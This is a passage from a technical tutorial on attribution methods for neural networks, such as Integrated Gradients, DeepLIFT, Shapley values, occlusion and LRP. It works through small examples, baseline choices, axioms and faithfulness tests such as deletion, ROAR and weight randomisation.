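DeepLIFT makes the same comparison one neuron at a time. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, run the network on both the baseline and the input. Under their Rescale rule, each neuron gets a multiplier:

m_j = (change in the neuron's activation) / (change in its weighted sum)

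A backward pass combines these multipliers with the weights, just as an ordinary backward pass combines slopes with weights. Multiplying the result for feature i by x_i − r_i gives that feature's score.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Start with every feature at its baseline and switch the features to their actual values one at a time, in random order. The Shapley value of a feature is the average change in the output when that feature switches:

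φ_i = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|!·(d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

Here d is the number of features, and f(S) is the output when the features in S have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S switch before i. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) introduced SHAP, a widely used family of methods for estimating these values.

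Occlusion returns one feature to its baseline, leaves the others alone and records the drop in the output:

occlusion_i = f(x) − f(x with x_i replaced by r_i)

LIME fits a linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input, gives more weight to the copies closest to the original, and uses the coefficients as scores.

### Different scores at the same input

The table gives the scores at A = (2, 1) in the example network, with (0, 0) as the baseline for methods that need one.

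| Method | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 2 | not a division of the output |
| Integrated Gradients | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| LRP-0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| z+ | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 |

The Shapley and occlusion scores require only four outputs: f(0, 0) = 0, f(2, 0) = 2 − 2 = 0, f(0, 1) = 1 − 0 = 1 and f(2, 1) = 2. Removing x1 from A lowers the output from 2 to 1, so its occlusion score is 1. Removing x2 lowers it from 2 to 0, so its score is 2. For the Shapley values, there are two orders:

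| Order | x1 adds | x2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| x1, then x2 | 0 | 2 |
| x2, then x1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Integrated Gradients uses the line from (0, 0) to A, where x1 is always twice x2. Both gates are open along the whole line, so the gradient is always (0, 2). In DeepLIFT, both multipliers are 1, because h1 and its sum both rise by 3, and h2 and its sum both rise by 1.

For positive features, the output is x2 plus the smaller of x1 and x2. At A, each of these two terms equals 1. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Shapley values and occlusion all assign the first term to x2, but they divide the second differently because it depends on both features. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT assign it all to x2, the smaller feature. The Shapley value splits it equally between x1 and x2. Occlusion assigns all of it to each feature, because removing either one makes the term zero, so its scores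 add up to 3 even though the output is 2.

Ancona and colleagues show that an occlusion score also equals the change in a feature times an average gradient, but the average is over a different route, along which only that feature changes. With x2 fixed at 1, raising x1 from 0 to 2 increases y one for one until x1 reaches 1 and has no effect after that. The average gradient is therefore 0.5, and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

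The z+ score for x1 is harder to justify as a comparison with (0, 0). On any path from (0, 0) to A where neither feature decreases, x2 is at most 1. Raising x1 increases the output only while x1 is smaller than x2, so x1 can add at most 1. The z+ rule gives x1 a score of 1.33 because the rule ignores h2.

At B = (1, 2), where the gradient is (1, 1), Integrated Gradients gives (1, 2), the Shapley values are (0.5, 2.5) and occlusion gives (1, 3).

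Sundararajan and colleagues compare Integrated Gradients and Shapley values on this example, the smaller of x1 and x2, and find it "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other". Shrikumar and colleagues consider it misleading to give all the credit to the smaller feature, because this hides the other feature's relevance. Their alternative to Rescale, called RevealCancel, treats the positive and negative changes in a neuron's sum separately. As Koenen and Wright describe it, the rule measures the effect of the positive change before and after adding the negative one, and averages the two effects.

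At A, the sum entering h2 gets +2 from x1 and −1 from x2. Adding the 2 first raises h2 from 0 to 2, while adding it after the −1 raises h2 from 0 to 1, so x1 contributes 1.5 on average. By the same method, x2 contributes −0.5. Subtracting these from the contributions to h1 (2 and 1) gives the Shapley values, (0.5, 1.5). With more features or layers, RevealCancel only approximates the Shapley values, because it groups all positive changes together and all negative ones together.

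### Saturation

An output is saturated when it has stopped responding to features that helped to produce it. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this with a small network:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)

For positive features, the output rises with x1 + x2 until the sum reaches 1, then stays at 1. At (1, 1), either feature alone is enough to keep the output at 1.

| Method, baseline (0, 0) | x1 | x2 |
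|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The hidden neuron's sum is 1 at the baseline and −1 at the input, so its activation falls from 1 to 0. DeepLIFT's multiplier is therefore (0 − 1) / (−1 − 1) = 0.5. The path from each feature has two weights of −1, which multiply to 1, so each feature gets 0.5. Integrated Gradients also gives each feature 0.5, because the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line from baseline to input and 0 for the second. For the Shapley value, whichever feature switches first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each feature averages 0.5 over the two orders.

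LRP-0 also gives both features zero, because the hidden neuron is inactive and the output's bias receives all the relevance.

Occlusion correctly gives x1 and x2 scores of zero, because removing either one alone leaves the output unchanged. It would be a mistake to conclude that neither feature matters, since removing both lowers the output from 1 to 0. When features can substitute for each other, it helps to also remove them in groups.

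Gradient × input scores can also jump at thresholds. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that for a neuron that computes ReLU(x − 10), the score of x jumps from 0 to 10 as x passes 10, although the output barely changes. The bias gets an offsetting score of −10. DeepLIFT gives biases no score, and with a baseline of 0 it gives x a score equal to the neuron's output, which rises from 0 without a jump.

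### Choosing a baseline

Scores also depend on the baseline. If we explain A against B instead of (0, 0), the output falls from 3 at B to 2 at A, so the scores must add up to −1. Integrated Gradients gives x1 a score of 0.5 and x2 a score of −1.5, whereas x2 scored 2 against (0, 0). The sign changes because x2 is higher at A than at (0, 0), which raises the output, but lower at A than at B, which reduces it.

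Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline where the output is close to zero and the input carries no signal, such as a black image for an object detector. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing the baseline by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For networks that take DNA sequences as input, they use the background frequencies of the four letters as the baseline, or average the scores from several baselines made by shuffling the sequence.

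Zero is the usual baseline, but a feature that equals its baseline always scores zero under these methods. With a black image as the baseline, for example, black pixels score zero even if the network recognises an object by its dark parts. Ancona and colleagues note that the network can't distinguish a missing feature from one that happens to have the baseline value.

Shapley values also depend on how absent features are replaced. SHAP often uses values from many background cases and averages the results, which Sarpong and Commey call the interventional version. The conditional version uses only values that are plausible given the features present. If x1 is always twice x2 in the data, each feature determines the other, so the conditional version gives them equal scores, even for a network that uses only one of them.

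Sarpong and Commey report that researchers disagree about which version to use. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum prefer the interventional version for almost all purposes, because the conditional one treats association as causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version for managing risk, because the interventional one tests the network on combinations of inputs that never occur. The interventional version has the stronger case for explaining what the network computes, because it can't give credit to a feature that the network ignores.

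### Shifting the inputs

Some scores change when only the scale of a feature changes. Suppose someone adds 3 to every value of x2 in the example network, as might happen after a change of units, and adjusts the biases to compensate:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 3)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2 + 3)

A is now (2, 4). The hidden activations are still 3 and 1, the output is still 2, and the gradient is still (0, 2). But gradient × input now gives x2 a score of 4 × 2 = 8 instead of 2.

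| Method | Original features | Shifted, baseline (0, 0) | Shifted, baseline (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | (0, 2) | (0, 8) | no baseline to move |
| Integrated Gradients | (0, 2) | (−1, 6) | (0, 2) |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | (0, 2) | (−1, 6) | (0, 2) |
| Shapley value | (0.5, 1.5) | (−0.5, 5.5) | (0.5, 1.5) |
| Occlusion | (1, 2) | (1, 7) | (1, 2) |

In the third column, a baseline of 0 corresponds to −3 on the original scale, so the methods compare the input with a different reference point. Moving the baseline along with the data restores the original scores.

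Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, compared attribution methods on an MLP with three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons that recognised handwritten digits with 98.3% accuracy. They built a second network that took the same images with pixels running from −1 to 0 instead of 0 to 1, and differed only in its first layer's biases. Both networks gave the same outputs and gradients for corresponding images. The heat maps from gradient × input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline changed, but those from Integrated Gradients with a black image as the baseline didn't, because black moved from 0 to −1 along with the other pixels.

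Kindermans and colleagues then added a checkerboard to every image, again with compensating biases. This time the black baseline failed too, and the checkerboard appeared in the heat map. They conclude that Integrated Gradients is reliable only for certain combinations of baseline and shift. But the baseline failed because it was defined as "the lowest pixel value everywhere", while a blank image now contains a checkerboard. Adding the checkerboard to the baseline would restore the scores exactly, because the formula depends on the difference between the input and the baseline.

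Gradient × input and LRP-0 have no baseline to adjust. In the Madrid electricity example, switching the temperature from Celsius to kelvin would add 273.15 to every value. On a 20 °C day, this would make the gradient × input score for temperature almost 15 times as large without changing the forecast.

### A house price with two baselines

The housing example in Oh's article shows how much the baseline can matter. Oh trained an MLP on the Boston housing data to predict an area's median house price, in thousands of dollars, from 13 features. One of these, lstat, is the percentage of residents whom the dataset classes as "lower status". For an area where lstat is 7.53, the network predicts a price of 29.06.

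For the same area, NNexplainer, Oh's contribution-matrix method, gives lstat a score of −8.56, while SHAP gives it +2.14. The feature seems to lower the price according to NNexplainer but raise it according to SHAP.

The two methods explain different quantities. NNexplainer divides the whole prediction of 29.06 among the features, so it measures each feature from zero. Because Oh scaled the features to run from 0 to 1, zero is roughly each feature's lowest value in the data. SHAP divides the difference between 29.06 and the average prediction, 23.18, so its scores add up to 5.88.

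Suppose each percentage point of lstat lowers the price by 0.4, the lowest lstat is 2 and the average is 13. An area at 7.53 is 5.53 points above the lowest value and 5.47 points below the average. The same downward slope therefore gives lstat a score of about −2.2 when the area is compared with the lowest-lstat area and about +2.2 when it is compared with an area of average lstat.

This explains the opposite signs but not the difference in size. NNexplainer uses the slopes at a single input, whereas SHAP averages changes in the output over many combinations of features, so their scores could differ in size even with the same baseline.

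The zero baseline also makes some of the other scores hard to interpret. It describes an imaginary area with the lowest value of every feature, including the fewest rooms per home. The number of rooms gets a score of +71.67, more than twice the predicted price, and negative scores for other features cancel most of it. An area that doesn't border the Charles River has a zero for that feature, so not bordering it can't count against the area, whatever the network has learned. A buyer who wants to know why this area is more expensive than usual would learn more from the comparison with the average.

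The average prediction can differ from the prediction for the average input. In the example network, the outputs at A and B average 2.5, but the output at their midpoint, (1.5, 1.5), is 3. Anyone explaining a prediction "against the average" should therefore state which average they use.

### Axioms

Since no one knows the correct scores in advance, Sundararajan and colleagues proposed judging methods by axioms, properties that any attribution should have:

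- Completeness: the scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.
- Sensitivity (a): if the input and baseline differ in just one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score.
- Sensitivity (b): a feature on which the output never depends gets a score of zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores.

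The table covers MLPs with ReLU neurons. "No biases" means that the method satisfies the axiom if the network has no biases and the baseline is zero.

| Method | Completeness | Sensitivity (a) | Sensitivity (b) | Implementation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | no | no | yes | yes |
| Gradient × input | no biases | no biases | yes | yes |
| Integrated Gradients | yes | yes | yes | yes |
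| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | yes | yes | no | no |
| Shapley value, fixed baseline | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Occlusion | no | yes | yes | yes |

The gradient violates the sensitivity (a) axiom on the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 2, but the gradient at x = 2 is zero. Occlusion satisfies the axiom, which applies only when the input and baseline differ in one feature. Occlusion gives two zeros in the saturation example, but the input there differs from the baseline in two features.

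Sarpong and Commey compare many methods in this way, but several of their entries don't hold up. They state that gradient × input is complete only for linear functions, although it is also complete for ReLU networks without biases, including the example network. One of their tables lists DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule and LRP with standard rules as implementation-invariant, while another calls both conditional. Sundararajan and colleagues had already published a counterexample:

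p = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

q = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

The two networks, p and q, always give the same output, because they could differ only when x1 is below 1, and both outputs are then zero. At (3, 1), where both outputs are 1, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks. With the same baseline, DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for p but (2, −1) for q. The bias of −1 is in the last neuron of p, so it reduces DeepLIFT's multiplier for both features, whereas in q it is in a neuron that only x1 feeds, so it reduces only x1's multiplier.

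The same example shows that DeepLIFT also fails sensitivity (b), which Sarpong and Commey say it satisfies unconditionally. A network that computes p − q always outputs zero, so neither feature affects the output. But DeepLIFT subtracts the two sets of scores and gives −0.5 to x1 and 0.5 to x2.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) repeats the finding that DeepLIFT and LRP depend on the implementation, while SHAP doesn't. For LRP, this depends on the rule. LRP-0 gives the same conflicting scores for p and q as DeepLIFT if it leaves biases out of the denominator, but gives the gradient × input scores, (3, −1), for both if it includes them.

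The z+ rule can give credit to a feature that has no effect at all. Consider a roundabout way of computing x1:

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(−x1 − x2) − ReLU(x2) + ReLU(−x2)

At (1, 1), only the first neuron contributes positively to the output. The z+ rule assigns all the relevance to that neuron, then divides it equally between x1 and x2. So x2 gets 0.5, even though it cancels out of the function.

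The axioms don't rule out either (0, 2) or (0.5, 1.5) at A, since Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both satisfy all of them. Sundararajan and colleagues add a symmetry requirement that two features get equal scores if swapping them never changes the output and they have the same input value and the same baseline value. They prove that the straight line is the only single path that guarantees this. But they acknowledge that an average over several paths can also satisfy the requirement, and the Shapley value is such an average.

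### When the methods agree

Ancona and colleagues prove that, for a linear model with a zero baseline, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, LRP-ε with a negligible ε, and occlusion all score each feature as its coefficient times its value. The Shapley value gives the same score, because changing a feature from zero to its actual value changes a linear model's output by the same amount whatever the other features' values are.

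They also prove that none of the methods can predict the effect of removing each possible group of features unless the model behaves linearly. At A, for example, removing x1 lowers the output by 1, removing x2 lowers it by 2, and removing both also lowers it by 2. The scores would have to be 1 and 2 to match the single removals, but they would have to add up to 2 to match the joint removal.

In a ReLU network without biases, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline also give the same scores as gradient × input and LRP-0. Ancona and colleagues prove this for DeepLIFT. It holds for Integrated Gradients because scaling all the features by a positive number scales every weighted sum by the same number, so no gate changes state along the line from zero to the input. Biases can make the methods' scores differ, as in the saturation example.

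DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients also agree exactly when a network has one hidden layer and a linear output, whatever the baseline and the nonlinear function. The proof is short:

1. On the straight line from the baseline to the input, each hidden neuron's weighted sum changes at a constant rate.
2. The average slope of its nonlinear function along the line is therefore the total change in its activation divided by the total change in its sum.
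3. This ratio is DeepLIFT's multiplier, so both methods multiply the same weights by the same numbers.

In deeper networks, the sums in later layers may not change at a constant rate, so DeepLIFT becomes an approximation. For the network q above, the methods give (2, −1) and (1.5, −0.5). Ancona and colleagues found that the approximation was usually good in their experiments, but poor in recurrent networks that multiply activations together. Sarpong and Commey credit them with a proof that the methods coincide for small changes to the input, but the paper by Ancona and colleagues contains no such proof. The claim is true of smooth networks, since both scores approach the gradient times the change, but it doesn't show how close the methods are at ordinary distances from the baseline.

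DeepLIFT and LRP differ most on functions that don't pass through zero. A logistic neuron with a weighted sum of 0.01 outputs about 0.5025. LRP-0 divides the output by the sum and gets a ratio of about 50, which can produce very large scores. DeepLIFT first subtracts the baseline activation of 0.5, so its multiplier is about 0.25.

Sarpong and Commey also say that DeepSHAP, which uses DeepLIFT's multipliers to estimate Shapley values, is exact for networks of linear and ReLU layers with one fixed baseline. The example network meets these conditions, but DeepSHAP with the Rescale rule gives (0, 2) at A, while the Shapley values are (0.5, 1.5).

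### Cost, access and choice of method

The table compares the work needed to explain one output with one baseline. The last column uses the 13 features of the housing network.

| Method | Access needed | Work for d features | Work for 13 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | gradients | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | the same |
| DeepLIFT | activations and weights | 2 forward passes and 1 backward pass | the same |
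| Integrated Gradients | gradients | usually 20 to 300 gradients | the same |
| Occlusion | outputs only | d + 1 forward passes | 14 |
| Exact Shapley values | outputs only | 2^d forward passes | 8,192 |

The range of steps for Integrated Gradients comes from Sundararajan and colleagues, who found it was enough to approximate the integral within 5%, though they needed 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation network. Completeness provides a simple check, since using too few steps usually leaves a gap between the sum of the scores and the change in the output.

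DeepLIFT needs access to the network's internals but little special code. Ancona and colleagues show that software can compute it with an ordinary backward pass after replacing the slope of each nonlinear function with DeepLIFT's ratio.

Exact Shapley values quickly become impractical to compute as the number of features grows, since 20 features already need about a million forward passes. Software then samples random orders or sets of features, so the scores vary from run to run. Oh cites this variation, and the time SHAP takes, as reasons to prefer NNexplainer. With 13 features, though, an exact calculation needs only 8,192 passes, which are quick for a small MLP, and it has no sampling variation. Averaging over 100 background cases would take up to 819,200 passes, which is still manageable for a small MLP.

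Occlusion and Shapley values also work on models whose weights are inaccessible. But they test the network on artificial combinations of feature values, such as (2, 0) at A, that may look nothing like the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that this distorts Shapley values. Integrated Gradients has a milder version of the same problem, because the points between the baseline and the input may also be unrealistic.

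The best method depends on the question. The gradient is useful for finding a small change that would move the output. Occlusion is useful for checking whether a prediction depended on one feature, for example whether a loan application would have scored higher with an average level of debt and everything else the same. Shapley values divide the difference between a prediction and a typical one among the features, splitting joint effects evenly, and are practical to compute for a dozen features. With hundreds or thousands of features, Integrated Gradients is more practical. DeepLIFT is faster still, and comparing the two on a few inputs would show whether DeepLIFT's approximation is close enough for the network.

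## How can one test whether the scores reflect the network's computation?

The axioms can't determine which scores to trust, so researchers also test the scores by experiment. They usually test faithfulness, the degree to which the scores match what the network computes. Samek and colleagues consider an explanation useless unless it identifies the features the model uses, and they infer that disturbing those features should harm the prediction.

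### Deletion tests

A deletion test, known as pixel flipping when the features are pixels, turns this inference into a procedure:

1. Score the features of an input and sort them from highest to lowest.
2. Replace the top feature with a neutral value, such as zero or the feature's average, and record the new output.
3. Replace the next feature as well, and continue until none are left.
4. Repeat this for many inputs and plot the average output, or the accuracy, against the number of features removed.
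5. Draw the same curve for features removed in random order, and often for the lowest scores first.

With faithful scores, the output should fall faster than it does in random order, and removing the lowest scores first should make it fall more slowly. For A in the example network, with zero as the neutral value, the outputs are:

| Order of removal | Start | After one removal | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
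| x2, then x1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| x1, then x2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Random order, on average | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |

LRP-0, Shapley values and occlusion all rank x2 first at A, so they beat the random order. The z+ rule ranks x1 first and does worse than it. Because the test uses only the order of the scores, it can't distinguish (0, 2) from (0.5, 1.5).

The neutral value is a baseline, and a deletion test is fair only to scores that share it. Changing the baseline can reverse the result. Suppose we replace each removed feature with 1.5, its average over A and B. Removing x2 now raises the output from 2 to 3, while removing x1 leaves it at 2. The output rises when we remove LRP-0's top feature, but this doesn't show that LRP-0 is wrong, because LRP-0 measures from zero and this test measures from (1.5, 1.5). Integrated Gradients with the test's baseline gives (0, −1), which correctly predicts the rise.

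A more common objection is that removing features creates inputs unlike anything in the training data. Suppose that x1 and x2 never differ by more than 1.5 in the data, and that the example network has an extra neuron, ReLU(x1 − x2 − 1.5), with an outgoing weight of 5. The neuron is inactive for every real case, so it never affects a real prediction. But removing x2 from A creates the input (2, 0), where the neuron adds 2.5 to the output. The output rises from 2 to 2.5 instead of falling to 0, which makes the correct ranking look wrong.

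Sarpong and Commey list the same weakness for occlusion, SHAP and LIME, so a deletion test shares it with some of the methods it is used to evaluate. Comparing the result with that of a random deletion order helps only partly, because deleting features in a different order produces different artificial inputs.

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) describes a test called ROAR, which removes the highest-scoring features from the data and trains a new model from scratch, so that the altered inputs are no longer unfamiliar to the model. In the original ROAR experiments, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop (a variant of the gradient that drops negative values during the backward pass) both did worse than random scores.

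But because ROAR retrains the network, it tests the data rather than the original network's computation. It measures how much information the removed features held that the others did not. Suppose a network relies on only one of two identical columns. Correct scores give that column all the credit, but after it is removed, a new network can use the copy and predict just as well, so the correct scores look wrong.

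The reverse procedure keeps the top features and retrains the network on them. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, review a 2022 air-pollution study in which a small subset of the inputs accounted for about 80% of the LRP relevance. A network retrained on that subset predicted about as well as the original, which shows that the subset is sufficient. Higgs and colleagues read the result as confirming which inputs are necessary, but the discarded inputs might have been sufficient too.

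For weather and climate models, they suggest altering physically linked variables together, as "super-features", so that the altered state could still occur. For tabular data, one could similarly replace a person's height and weight with both values from another real person. This makes the test inputs more realistic, but the test can then no longer measure the effect of each feature separately.

### Tests with known answers

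Researchers can also generate data in which they have decided which features matter. Grisci, Krause and Dorn, in *Relevance aggregation for neural networks interpretability and knowledge discovery on tabular data*, did this to test a global score for MLPs built from LRP. Their method has four steps:

1. Run LRP on every test case, using LRP-αβ with α = 2 and β = 1 in the hidden layers and the w² rule at the input layer.
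2. Take absolute values and divide them by the largest in that case, so that every case has the same weight.
3. Average each feature's scores over the cases in each class.
4. Average the results over the classes, so that a large class doesn't drown out a small one.

Both averages are geometric means, which outliers affect less than ordinary means.

One dataset had 50 binary features and a target equal to the exclusive-or (XOR) of two of them, which is 1 when exactly one of the two is 1. Neither feature predicts the target by itself, so a method that examines one column at a time should fail. The table gives the share of the truly relevant features that each method placed at the top of its ranking. (For the decision tree, it is the share that appeared anywhere in the tree.)

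| Data | Features | Relevant | Relevance aggregation | Decision tree | mRMR | Kruskal–Wallis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR, two classes | 50 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Three classes | 1,000 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Numerical target | 100 | 4 | 0.97 | 0.75 | – | – |

The last two columns show results from standard statistical methods for selecting features. In one of the XOR networks, the two relevant features scored 0.92 and 0.90, and the next highest scored 0.06.

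This is strong evidence that the method can find relevant features in data, but weaker evidence that the scores describe the network, because the researchers know the rule that generated the data but not the rule that the network learned. For example, one of the decision trees trained on the XOR data used seven irrelevant features and neither of the two relevant ones. A faithful explanation of that tree would list those seven features and score zero in the table.

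For the XOR networks, the two rules probably agree, because the networks had an average F1 score of 0.98 on test data, which is hard to achieve without using the right features. (F1 combines two kinds of classification error, and 1 is perfect.) The three-class networks reached only 0.69. When Grisci and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a different kind of classifier, on just the five top-ranked features, it reached 0.92. The networks must therefore have been handling the irrelevant features badly, and a full account of their decisions would have to include that.

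A deletion test on the same networks supports this reading. Grisci and colleagues removed features by setting them to zero, their average after scaling. The F1 score dropped abruptly when they removed the highest-scoring features first and declined gradually when they removed features in random order. Removing the lowest-scoring features first sometimes improved the F1 score, so those features were affecting the output despite their low scores.

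A test based on the data can also count a correct score as an error. This can happen when the network uses a suppressor variable, a feature unrelated to the target, to cancel noise in another feature.

We can set the network's weights by hand to remove the uncertainty about what it has learned. The roundabout network that always outputs x1 is one such test, and the z+ rule failed it by giving half of the relevance to x2. These tests can catch a method that credits an unused feature, but they can't determine how to divide a joint effect, such as that of x1 and x2 at A.

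Grisci and colleagues also applied their method to real data, where nobody knows the relevant features. One set of networks used the activity of 54,676 genes to classify 151 tissue samples as healthy or as one of five types of breast cancer. They had to remove a much larger share of the top genes than in the synthetic data before the F1 score began to fall noticeably. They conclude that the networks relied on thousands of genes. Another possible reason is that the remaining genes carried much of the same information, since the activity of different genes is often correlated.

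They then trained a support vector machine on the top ten genes, and its F1 score rose from 0.91 to 0.96. The top features improved this second classifier on every dataset. The improvement shows that the features are useful, which is again a fact about the data. Other ways of choosing features can also produce it. On one dataset of exam results, features chosen by a decision tree improved the second classifier more than those chosen by relevance scores.

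### Testing explanations against known equations

Higgs and colleagues used a system whose equations are known exactly, so they could compare the scores with numbers as well as with a list of relevant features. The Lorenz-63 system is a simplified model of convection in a fluid, and a standard example of chaos. Its state has three coordinates:

dx/dt = 10·(y − x)

dy/dt = x·(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = x·y − (8/3)·z

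The state moves around two lobes shaped like the wings of a butterfly. Near the centre, a tiny change can determine which lobe it enters next.

They trained an MLP with ReLU neurons and hidden layers of 128, 64 and 64 to take the current state and predict the state 0.25 time units later. Its predictions explained 99.99% of the variance on test data. They then applied seven methods: the gradient, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, exact Shapley values and three versions of LRP.

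For comparison, they calculated from the equations, without using the network, how much each coordinate of the future state changes with each coordinate of the present one. This gives a 3 × 3 table of derivatives at every point. They then put these derivatives into the formulas for the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients to get a reference for each family of methods. The gradient × input family includes LRP, and the Integrated Gradients family includes Shapley values.

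At 500 points, they measured how often the scores had the right sign, how often they identified the most influential coordinate, how well they ranked all three coordinates, and how strongly their sizes correlated with the reference. Each of the two families of attribution methods came closest to its own reference. The table gives two of these measures for both families. The size correlations with their own references exclude LRP with α = 1 and β = 0.

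| Reference | Correct signs | Correlation of sizes |
|---|---|---|
| The family's own | 0.90 to 1.00 | 0.86 to 0.99 |
| Another family's | 0.65 to 0.76 | 0.19 to 0.33 |

The same method could thus look excellent or poor on the same network, depending on the reference used. This experiment can't be used to choose between the families, because each reference already contains the formula of the family it is supposed to test. If the network's derivatives are accurate, every family will look good against its own reference. Xiong and colleagues' test of joint relevance had a similar bias.

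The comparison within the LRP family is more informative. The scores from gradient × input had a correlation of 0.95 with those from LRP-ε and LRP-γ, but only 0.68 with those from LRP with α = 1 and β = 0. Higgs and colleagues applied the α = 1, β = 0 rule in just one layer and used LRP-ε in the others, so ignoring negative contributions in a single layer was enough to make the scores differ from the rest. They warn that the rule can distort explanations of physical systems, where opposing influences often balance each other.

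Most surprisingly, six of the seven methods gave scores closer to the physical reference where small disturbances grow very unevenly in different directions, even though the network's forecasts tended to be slightly worse there. This uneven growth happens mostly near the centre. On the stable lobes, the forecasts were better but the scores were further from the reference.

Accurate outputs don't guarantee accurate derivatives. Adding 0.01·sin(100x) to a function changes its value by at most 0.01 but its slope by up to 1. On the stable lobes, a network can have many such slope errors and still forecast well.

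Software computes a network's gradient exactly, so if the gradient differs from the derivative in the physical equations, the error comes from the network, which has learned a different rule. Higgs and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison in which the gradients of GraphCast, a neural network that forecasts weather, were numerically exact but overestimated the effect of moisture by a factor of ten. A faithful explanation of GraphCast should include that overestimate. Comparing scores with physics is therefore a good way to test whether a network has learned the physics, if we already trust the scores.

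Higgs and colleagues also question robustness tests, which penalise an explanation for changing when the input changes slightly. Near a tipping point, a small change in the input alters how much each feature matters. In the example network, the gradient jumps from (0, 2) to (1, 1) as x1 falls below x2, and a method that smoothed out this jump would be less faithful.

### Randomising the weights

If scores reflect what a network has learned, they should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and applied them to image classifiers, including an MLP that recognised handwritten digits.

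The first test replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the first. After each replacement, the tester recomputes the map of scores and compares it with the original. A variant randomises only one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights in the others. The second test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network has learned no real connection between images and labels, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

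The gradient passed, as did GradCAM, which highlights the regions of an image that matter to the last convolutional layer. Guided Backprop and its combination with GradCAM failed because their maps hardly changed even when most of the network was random. Sixt and colleagues later found that some of this stability came from a software bug, which had kept the Guided Backprop maps identical when the early layers were randomised. Their corrected maps still didn't change when they randomised the last layer.

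Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients produced maps that still looked like the original image after the network's weights were randomised. The absolute scores also stayed similar to those from before randomisation, but the correlation between signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

Adebayo and colleagues attribute this to multiplying the gradient by the input. Take four pixels with values (0, 0, 5, 3) and unrelated gradients from two networks, (2, −1, 1, −2) and (−1, 3, −2, 1). The products are (0, 0, 5, −6) and (0, 0, −10, 3). Both maps highlight the last two pixels, because the first two products are zero regardless of the gradient, but the signs are opposite. Someone who looked only at which pixels were highlighted would think the two networks had used the same evidence. An edge detector, which uses no network, also produced maps that looked like plausible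 explanations.

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, notes that the methods that failed had done well on other measures of quality. Good results on those measures therefore do not guarantee that a method depends on the trained weights.

We can run a small version of the test on the example network by changing only the weight from h2 to the output. The hidden activations at A remain 3 and 1.

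| Weight of h2 | Output | LRP-0 | z+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | (0, 2) | (1.33, 0.67) |
| −2 | 1 | (−2, 3) | (0.67, 0.33) |
| −4 | −1 | (−6, 5) | (−0.67, −0.33) |

The proportions of the LRP-0 scores change each time. Under z+, x1 always gets two thirds of the relevance and x2 gets one third, because the rule ignores h2 whenever its weight is negative. Only the overall size and sign change, and most software removes the difference in size by rescaling the map before displaying it.

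### Why some maps stop depending on the output

Sixt and colleagues found a similar failure in many propagation rules for deep networks and traced it to the multiplication of non-negative matrices.

Under the z+ rule, each layer divides relevance according to a table of shares, none of which is negative. Propagating through several layers multiplies these tables together. Suppose that two outputs feed back into two neurons, and that every layer has the same table of shares:

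M = (0.6, 0.4; 0.4, 0.6)

The explanation starts with (1, 0) for the first output and (0, 1) for the second. The last column uses a different table, (1.5, −0.5; −0.5, 1.5), whose columns also add up to 1 but contain negative shares.

| Layers passed | First output | Second output | First output, with negative shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | (1.5, −0.5) |
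| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | (2.5, −1.5) |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) | (4.5, −3.5) |

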